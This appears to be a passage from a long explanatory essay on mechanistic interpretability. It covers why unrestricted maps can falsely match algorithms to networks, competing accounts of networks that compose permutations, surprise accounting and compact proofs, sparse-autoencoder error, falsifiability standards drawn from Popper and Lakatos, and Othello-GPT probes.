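Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that does the task, some map matches it perfectly to the network. The activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can in effect look up the input, work out what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose activations that make the network output that answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect match is no evidence of how the network does the task.

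The assumptions are mostly reasonable. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in some networks.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be found in practice, which the theorem doesn't show. They used indirect object identification, the task of working out, for example, whether Mary or John receives an apple. The candidate algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, this algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

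Sutter and colleagues respond to their own result by arguing that researchers have to restrict the map, and that the right restriction depends on the case. A linear map is sensible if there is reason to think the network encodes a variable linearly. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into an argument. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map itself had learned some of the task. A linear map could also miss something that the network encodes non-linearly.

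A researcher who has no reason to expect a linear encoding has to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map, and there is no agreed way to do this. Researchers who use probes argued over the same problem some years earlier and never settled it.

A more practical check is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A researcher who had run this test first would not have believed the match. Running the same search on a randomised network would also have exposed the problem, because the search scores 100% there too, and the trained network can't beat that.

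### How small networks multiply shuffles

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the result of combining several elements in a row doesn't depend on which neighbouring pair is combined first.

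The six ways to shuffle three cups in a row form a group. If the cups start as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. The notation x ⋆ y means "do y, then x". Given x and y, the network has to output the single shuffle z that has the same effect as x ⋆ y.

The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer, and give each candidate z the score

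bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Neuron i adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y and replaces a negative total with zero. It then raises or lowers each candidate's score by some multiple of the result.

**The representation account.** Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns shuffles into matrices. Put the three cups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix ρ can describe, and multiplying the matrices combines the shuffles:

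ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x ⋆ y).

Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and call it irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. On this account, the network multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. When z is the right answer, ρ(x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹) is the matrix that changes nothing, and its trace is 2. Three of the wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

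The numbers from 0 to 58 also form a group under addition with remainder 59. There, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is

2cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is twice the Clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues accordingly treat the earlier trigonometric algorithm for modular addition as a special case of their own.

**The coset account.** Stander and colleagues studied the same task but concluded that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, a set of shuffles such as those that move the first cup to second place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarises their conclusion.

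For example, suppose y moves the first cup to place p, and x moves whatever is in place q to second place. Together, the two shuffles move the first cup to second place only if p = q. The neuron can assign a different number to each place and subtract p's number from q's, which gives zero if p = q. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the scores of all the shuffles that move the first cup to second place, compared with the others. A partner neuron with the signs reversed can do the same when the result is negative.

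Three cups and three places give nine such tests. None counts against the right answer. A wrong answer puts two or three cups in the wrong place, so two or three tests count against it. If every candidate starts with 2 points and loses one for each test that counts against it, the right answer scores 2, three of the wrong answers score 0, and the other two score −1.

These are exactly the scores that the traces give. In this idealised case, the two accounts agree about every candidate for every pair of inputs, so comparing outputs can't show which is right. They describe different steps inside the network, but both leave steps out. Wu and colleagues point out that the representation account does not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The coset account does not specify which numbers the neurons should use, and many choices that satisfy it would produce a bad network.

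### An account that combines them

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at the weights and found structure that both groups had missed. In the example with three cups, treat the corners of the triangle as three arrows of length 1 from its centre. Every shuffle permutes these arrows. The network has a neuron for each pair of arrows b and b′, nine in all, and up to scaling its weights are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′,

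where a is a direction that all nine neurons share.

Each of these weights is a combination of the entries of ρ, as the representation account requires. But l(x) can take only three values, because x can only send one arrow to the position of another. It is therefore constant on cosets, as the coset account requires. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function with both properties has this form. Both earlier teams were therefore right about individual neurons but lacked an account of how the neurons fit together.

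Adding up the nine neurons' contributions shows why the method works. The score of z depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹. For the right answer, this is always the shuffle that changes nothing, so the right answer gets the same score whatever x and y are. Neurons with b = b′ have zero activation. Two different arrows have b · b′ = −½, so every other neuron adds half its activation to the score of the right answer. For a wrong answer, some neurons subtract their whole activation instead, so its score can't be higher.

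The account also explains an older puzzle. For shuffles of five objects, two of the irreducible representations use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues calculate that the common one needs at least 5 arrows and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons. When all the representations are ranked by how often networks learn them, the order follows the number of arrows, not the size of the matrices.

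### Checking the accounts by proof

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning each into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score is above every other answer's. It also calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this difference, the real network must give the right answer. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because its idealised network will be too far from the real one.

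One study trained 100 networks on the 120 shuffles of five objects, which give 14,400 pairs of inputs. The networks had an average accuracy of 100% across all the pairs, and testing every pair took 2.20 seconds per network.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not stated |

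The average for the combined account obscures how much the guarantee varied between networks. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and around 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks worked differently. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the pairs of arrows had no neuron. Excluding these networks left 55, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. Those 55 account for 50.4 percentage points of the overall average (0.55 × 91.7%), so the other 45 must have contributed almost nothing to it.

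But all the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe. A researcher who checked only individual neurons would have found the expected pattern in every network, including those whose algorithm is still not understood.

Interventions had not settled the matter either. Stander and colleagues had run several, and the results fitted the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account cannot be right and got results in the same direction. The interventions' success was therefore weak support for the account, although their failure could have counted strongly against it.

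A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. Nobody has a formal rule for translating an informal explanation into a program, so Wu and colleagues wrote the account's program themselves, and they concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The 45 high guarantees are much stronger evidence, because each is a proof about a particular network.

### What happened with modular addition

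Research on modular addition has developed similarly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* filled the gap in the Pizza account by showing how a layer doubles an angle. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper treats the layer's neurons as summing many small slices to approximate an integral, and uses this to bound the network's error far faster than trying every input. They suspect that their own networks with missing pairs do something similar, replacing the full sum with an approximation.

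McCracken and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza share one algorithm. Their account resembles the coset account, because in both, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set. Such claims call for caution, because all the networks that multiply shuffles had the expected neurons, but the full algorithm gave a useful proof for fewer than half of them. It would be good to know for what share of trained networks the shared modular addition algorithm gives a similar guarantee.

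### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over shuffles to raise the general question of how to choose between two explanations that both seem valid. They collect criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science, and argue that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. The three they consider most important for this choice are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

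Simplicity can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program, and these measures may rank two explanations differently. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log(probability of the data) − complexity.

If both terms are in bits, an amendment that adds 10 bits of complexity must make the data at least 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as probable to be worthwhile.

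They also value unification, which they measure by comparing the joint probability of several observations with the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5 and implies that either both occur or neither does. Their joint probability is 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would be if they were independent, so the explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit for connecting them.

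For the shuffles, some of these criteria favour the combined account and others don't. It unifies more than its rivals, because it derives two properties of neurons and the popularity of certain representations from one structure. It is also harder to vary, because changing the shared direction a in some of the neurons breaks its derivation, while the coset account would still hold after many changes to the neurons' numbers. But the popularity of the representations was already published, so explaining it doesn't count as fruitfulness on this definition. Simplicity would probably have favoured the earlier accounts, because they left out the difficult steps.

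In the network with two copies of its input, preferring the smallest circuit is misleading because it leaves A alone or B alone and rules out the circuit with both parts, which is the only one that predicts every intervention. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation, and they question why a quite different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node.

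*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats A and B alike can favour one of the two smallest circuits over the other, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. The circuits have the same length, number of parts and fit to the data, and they are equally hard to vary. They therefore score equally on all of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues, and adding more virtues of the same kind won't separate them.

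The virtues are still useful for discarding explanations that nobody should take seriously, such as a map that works only for the names it was trained on, and they are a reasonable guide to which explanation to test first. But when several explanations pass the same tests, the virtues are poor evidence that the one they favor is the one the network implements. An intervention for which the explanations predict different results gives much stronger evidence.

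If no such intervention is available, researchers should report all the explanations that tie. Classical mechanics has a similar tie. Méloux and colleagues note that its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Whether a tie matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that cites either copy is enough to predict the output of the network with two copies. But if an engineer deletes A to remove the behaviour, it will continue because B is still there.

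## Measuring how much remains unexplained

A real mechanism may account for only part of a regularity, so finding one doesn't settle whether to keep looking. Suppose a circuit reproduces 96% of a model's correct answers in arithmetic. If the other 4% are scattered randomly among the problems, there is probably little more to find, but if they are all subtractions that involve borrowing, the model has some other method for those that the circuit doesn't explain.

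Whether to keep looking depends on how much remains unexplained and whether the remainder has structure. The variance that the Clock formula failed to explain was evidence against the formula because it had a pattern, which the Pizza method predicted.

A useful measure of how much remains unexplained also has to count the length of the explanation. Otherwise, a full list of inputs and outputs would count as a perfect explanation, because it leaves nothing unexplained.

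### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a measure of this kind:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the regularity given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The first term counts the facts about the network that must happen to hold for the explanation to apply, and the second measures what remains unexplained.

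ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits as input. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through their own tree of seven gates, and a final gate joins the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit returns TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

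The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so the remainder falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

Next, compare each wire in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. For the eight pairs of wires that carry the inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. For the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 facts take 15 bits, and they imply that matching wires tend to carry opposite values. The correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each of the three layers of gates, which leaves −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate returns FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, and the probability of that is now

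¼ × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875.

The circuit should therefore return TRUE about 78% of the time, and the remainder is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which take 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not both" means "at least one is not", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, which leaves nothing to explain.

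| Explanation | Bits spent | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows why the total can be a poor guide to when to stop. The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to describe and reduced the remainder by barely more than that, so it looked almost worthless, even though it was most of the way to a complete explanation. A researcher who gave up whenever a step failed to lower the total noticeably would have stopped at 107 bits, when the total could still fall by another 84.

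The best explanation also depends on the number of inputs tested. With only 50 inputs, "the final gate is an OR" would total 1 + 50 × 0.415, or about 21.8 bits, which is less than the full explanation's 23. The full explanation has the lower total only with 54 or more inputs.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the regularity. A circuit whose gates were chosen by coin tosses would have this pattern about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries. If someone had generated that many circuits and kept one that always returned TRUE, we should expect a total of about 23 bits and would have no reason to look for a better explanation. ARC instead built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate, so any further pattern would be a fluke. The comparison is much harder for a trained network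 because it was selected by training.

The same rule covers memorised facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of them if no other explanation has a lower total.

### The choice of reference class

These counts assume that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR and that every wire was equally likely to have a NOT gate. This set of possible circuits is the reference class, and ARC's choice of it is somewhat arbitrary. If the final gate could have been any of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, identifying it would take 4 bits instead of 1. If circuits always came with a negated copy of their top half, the pattern would take no bits and the total would be 1 bit.

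Nobody has found a principled way to choose the reference class. The problem is worse for a language model, because there is no obvious set of networks that it might have been. We can still compare totals from the same reference class, but saying that a regularity has "23 bits of surprise" means little by itself.

Surprise accounting resembles the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose a model for a set of data. They prefer the model that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. This total also depends on an arbitrary choice of description language. Changing the language alters the lengths by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 or 30 bits matters when the total is 23.

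The two methods serve different purposes. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select the rule "always return TRUE". This rule is an excellent summary of the data, but it does not explain why this particular circuit follows it.

In ARC's example the regularity is certain, because anyone can check every input. With a real model, a researcher might know only that a bad output did not appear in a million samples. They could look for the lowest-total explanation of that finding and then work out what it implies about all the other inputs. In ARC's example, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs", and it shows that the output is TRUE on every input.

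### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured understanding by what it allowed them to prove. They trained 151 small networks, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one lower, then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 50, 51 and 7, it gives 51 a little over three quarters of its attention and 50 nearly all the rest.

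A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use knowledge of the network to skip cases. The length of the "cubic" proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It uses the fact that, in this architecture, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention increases with the size of a number. They group the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for the group.

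Gross and colleagues also counted unexplained dimensions, the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour in full if the proof's structural assumptions were correct.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
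| Quadratic, with simplified attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations by only another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

Better understanding can also improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. When Gross and colleagues ignored their knowledge of which quantities barely vary, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9%, though it took about the same number of operations. The accuracy of the explanation matters too. In these networks, one pattern in the table of attention scores is typically about 620 times as strong as the next. Proofs that keep only that pattern and treat the rest as error gave tighter guarantees for the networks where it was more dominant.

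A proof is a stricter test than ablation with zeros or typical values, because it must hold even for the worst values the unexplained parts could take.

### Why worst cases add up

That assumption also blocks the method on larger networks. Suppose a score contains 10,000 small errors of size 0.001 that are as likely to be positive as negative. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. But if nobody can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads its rivals by 1, the network is almost always correct, but the proof can't guarantee that any of its answers are.

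Something similar happened in the networks that find the largest number, where the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Keeping only the dominant pattern of the whole table leaves a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the discarded parts combine, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why noise doesn't build up across layers. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they gained no qualitatively new insight into the networks from the proofs.

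ARC, which funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are not a workable goal. Proving that something lacks structure is generally hard, as with the digits of π. ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, in which researchers assume there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For example, one neuron in an image network might detect curves by combining signals from an earlier curve detector. A proof would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels those signals, while a heuristic explanation lets researchers assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

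For the networks that find the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were, but estimates can be wrong. If a network had a rare trigger for bad behaviour that nobody had noticed, the estimate would leave it out, whereas a valid proof would have to account for it.

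Later attempts at proofs have covered harder tasks but not large models. The proofs for networks that compose permutations still cover only a single hidden layer. Episode *40* of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Gross, presents proofs as a benchmark for interpretability, a more modest aim than certifying a large model. Even a proof with a weak guarantee can help compare two explanations of the same small network.

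### The part that sparse autoencoders miss

For a large language model, the most direct measurement of a remainder comes from sparse autoencoders, whose sums of features never exactly match the activation x. The difference,

error(x) = x − SAE(x),

is what researchers call dark matter. Earlier work had found that larger autoencoders leave less of it, but that the error seems to approach a level above zero.

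Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this error has structure by trying to predict it from the activations with linear formulas. They used about 247,000 activations from each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), fitting the formulas on 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

The formulas predicted the size of the error well, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance across the autoencoders. The error itself, including its direction, was harder to predict. The share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72% and was typically about half. Larger autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

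Suppose an activation is a sum of features that point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder has not learned some of them. A linear formula can pick out the missing directions, so it should be able to predict this part of the error. This part should also shrink as the autoencoder grows, and it did. Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part that a linear formula cannot predict. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the autoencoders grew by orders of magnitude. In some other layers it fell slightly.

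If that trend continued, larger autoencoders would never remove the nonlinear error. In the extrapolation, some predictable error also remained even at very large sizes.

Several tests suggest that the two parts differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, in a case where the two were about equal in size. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. These modest differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show that it contains none.

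When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation, the model predicts text less well, and nonlinear error contributes to this decline roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error by choosing the active features with a better algorithm. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier components of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so a little of it may come from computations that researchers could trace.

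Predicting the error also doesn't explain it. For a model whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, such as Gemma 2 9B, the linear formula has nearly 13 million coefficients. Its predictions show that the remainder has structure, which is a reason to keep looking, but they don't show what the structure means.

Later work suggests that a small remainder is weak evidence that the explained part is right. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how autoencoders scale when some features are curved or many-dimensional instead of single directions, such as the circle on which a model places the months. An autoencoder can reduce its error by using more directions to cover the same circle more finely, without finding anything new. The problem was even clearer in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, where most of the autoencoders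 explained much of the variance but missed nearly all the true features.

### How often a method gives an answer

What remains unexplained can also consist of whole cases where a method finds nothing useful. Anthropic's findings about rhyme and about 36 + 59 came from attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs include error terms for whatever the features miss, so dark matter is a problem for them too. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

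Anthropic was unusually candid in reporting that figure, and readers of the successful cases need it. But it is hard to compare with other measurements, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. Anthropic also said that even on prompts where the method worked, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Someone deciding whether to apply the method to a new regularity can reasonably use a quarter as a first guess at p, the chance that the search succeeds, as long as the new prompts resemble the ones Anthropic tried.

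### Precision and metric

Every figure in this section depends on a choice of what to measure and how precisely. Vaintrob (2025) writes in *Dmitry's Koan* that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

He gives two absurd extremes. At one, a table of which words tend to follow short sequences of three or four words achieves most of a large language model's improvement in prediction over a random network, yet nobody thinks the table explains the model. At the other, a complete account of the network would have to cover all the noise left by the training data, the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some error is unavoidable because a network built from straight-line pieces can only approximate a smooth function such as a cosine.

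The word table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the prediction error, or loss, is 11 for a random network, 4 for the table and 2 for the model. With the random network as the baseline, the table recovers 7 of the 9 units of loss between the baseline and the model, or 78%. If the baseline is instead a small language model with a loss of 3.3, the percentage is negative, because the table does worse than the baseline. The gap between the table and the model is 2 units in both cases.

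The same number can also mean different things for different models. A common measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next word. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that a given divergence probably means far more internal structure has been lost in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If GPT-4 lost 95% of its circuits, the remaining 5% might still get many common words roughly right. An explanation of a strong model could therefore score well while omitting nearly everything that makes the model strong.

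According to Vaintrob, it is not sensible to try to explain everything that improves the model's predictions. Networks use spare capacity to memorise individual examples, and each memorised example helps a little. Ignoring whatever helps only on the training data doesn't solve the problem, because some memorised examples also help on new text. For instance, a few dozen websites might repeat a line from an obscure piece of fan fiction. Memorising that line would help the network predict new text that contains it, but few researchers would want a separate account of how the network stores it.

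Vaintrob proposes making the network worse on purpose. A researcher chooses a higher loss, then uses an algorithm that mixes training steps with random noise to sample weights that are near the trained ones and produce that loss. Ideally this removes memorised lines first, because they take up a lot of capacity for little benefit, and leaves the general mechanisms. The researcher then tests the explanation on the degraded network. If it accounts for nearly everything there, it is complete at that level of loss. Comparisons with older models could make the scale easier to picture. For example, an explanation of a new model might predict text as well as a model from several years earlier. The proposal is untested, and Vaintrob expects that in most networks the general and narrow mechanisms will not separate cleanly.

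Ayonrinde and Jaburi, crediting the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, add that a level of precision means nothing without a chosen metric. They argue that both choices depend on what the explanation is for, so there is no neutral measure of how much of a network researchers understand.

This weakens any claim that an explanation is complete, but researchers can still make useful claims that others can check, such as that a circuit reproduces the full model's accuracy to within one percentage point on a stated set of inputs. They have to choose both the metric and the precision beforehand, because almost any explanation is complete by some measure. An explanation that covers 90% of cases may be enough for a company to make goblins rarer, but it can't support a guarantee that a model will never take some dangerous action.

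## Telling productive persistence from a commitment nothing could refute

Nearly every explanation of a network leaves something out, so a researcher who wants to keep searching can point to what is missing. Some of these searches eventually succeed, while others go on for years because the researcher has an answer to every failure. They differ mostly in whether the researcher has said which results would count against the idea, and whether changes made to the idea after a failure lead to new predictions that turn out to be right.

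### Why no failed search refutes the general claim

Nobody can prove that every regularity in a neural network has a short explanation, because that would require explaining every regularity in every network. In practice, a failed search can't refute the claim either, because the searchers may have missed a short explanation.

In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins compared claims of this kind to the claim that a house is haunted. A quiet night doesn't refute that claim, because a ghost may be invisible, but rustling noises and a moving shape give it some support. Similarly, attention sinks and glitch tokens seem to support the general claim about networks, but unexplained oddities never count against it.

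Watkins (1958), in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics*, did not dismiss such doctrines as meaningless. They are compatible with any finite set of observations, but they still conflict with some theories. For example, the general claim conflicts with the theory that a network has memorised a list of random labels. Hempel (1958) was not persuaded that Watkins had found a class of statements that are factual but not empirical. *The Status of Determinism* takes a more moderate view of the similar principle that everything has an explanation. It counts each well-tested explanation as a small step towards verifying the principle and each failed search as a small step towards falsifying it.

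A belief like this can still be a good reason to start work. Potts treats the doubt that interpretability is possible as "a call to action", and expects researchers to find better approaches if the current ones fail. An experiment on one network can refute a particular candidate explanation but not that general expectation, so confidence in the expectation shouldn't make any candidate more acceptable.

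Researchers can make a claim testable by specifying where the explanation should be found. Banno (2020), discussing Watkins's paper on a philosophy forum, gives the example of a flying saucer hidden in an American military base. If inspectors search every known base and find nothing, a believer can say that the right base is secret. But a search could refute the claim "There is a flying saucer in this hangar". A researcher can likewise replace "the network represents the board somehow" with "a linear probe on layer 6 can read the colour of each square with at least 95% accuracy".

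### Amendments that predict and amendments that only protect

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. But a researcher whose prediction fails can blame another assumption behind the prediction instead of the theory, and is sometimes right to do so. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the irregularity.

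Imre Lakatos drew a standard from cases like these in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He judged research programmes, each a series of theories sharing a central idea that its supporters protect by changing other assumptions. A programme progresses if those changes lead to predictions of new facts and researchers confirm some of them, and it degenerates if the changes only explain failures after the fact. The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were equally bold, because both gave astronomers a place to look, but only Neptune was found.

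An ad hoc amendment rescues an explanation from a failed test but predicts nothing new. Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head carries a date, removes the head, and finds that the output doesn't change. Replying that "other parts must have compensated" is ad hoc, although compensation does occur in neural networks. If the researcher instead names a second head and predicts that removing both will stop the behaviour, the reply is testable.

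Ayonrinde and Jaburi's fruitfulness criterion applies the same standard. They distinguish novel success, on new data, from mundane success, on data the explanation's author already had. They compare novel success to a model's score on a test set, and mundane success to its score on its training data.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He allowed that it might recover, so sticking with it could be rational as long as its supporters admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that this made the standard empty, because anybody who is allowed to wait can always wait a little longer. The objection is fair if the standard has to determine when to stop. A limit has to come from other considerations, such as the effort required and the falling chance of success.

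Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that interpretability researchers often had no clear hypothesis. They asked researchers to state in advance what a positive result and a null result would look like. Their main example is saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to the network. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using any information about the network.

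The claim that saliency maps help people understand a network is also testable, since people who understand the network better should be better at predicting its answers. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which the maps didn't improve people's predictions and another in which they helped only slightly. They also note that some critics of saliency methods designed improved versions, and that other researchers then found serious flaws in those. Leavitt and Morcos think this shows the value of iteration and replication. By Lakatos's standard, this cycle of revision was progress only where an improved method also passed a new test.

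### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, changing their colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

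Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. Their error rate was only slightly higher on a network with random weights, at 26.7% or more. Non-linear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

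This was evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Before the question was settled, Chris Olah had reportedly predicted that the non-linear probes were building on a simpler linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear hypothesis but changed the feature they probed for. Because the model plays both sides, they tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On their data, a linear probe for black and white reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while one for mine and yours reached 99.6%.

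A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when c and t match, so the model's feature is

m = c × t.

To recover the colour, a probe has to calculate c = m × t. A linear probe can't multiply two values from the activations, and m alone doesn't give the colour, because it equals c on black's turns and −c on white's. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication, so its success did not show that the model stored colours.

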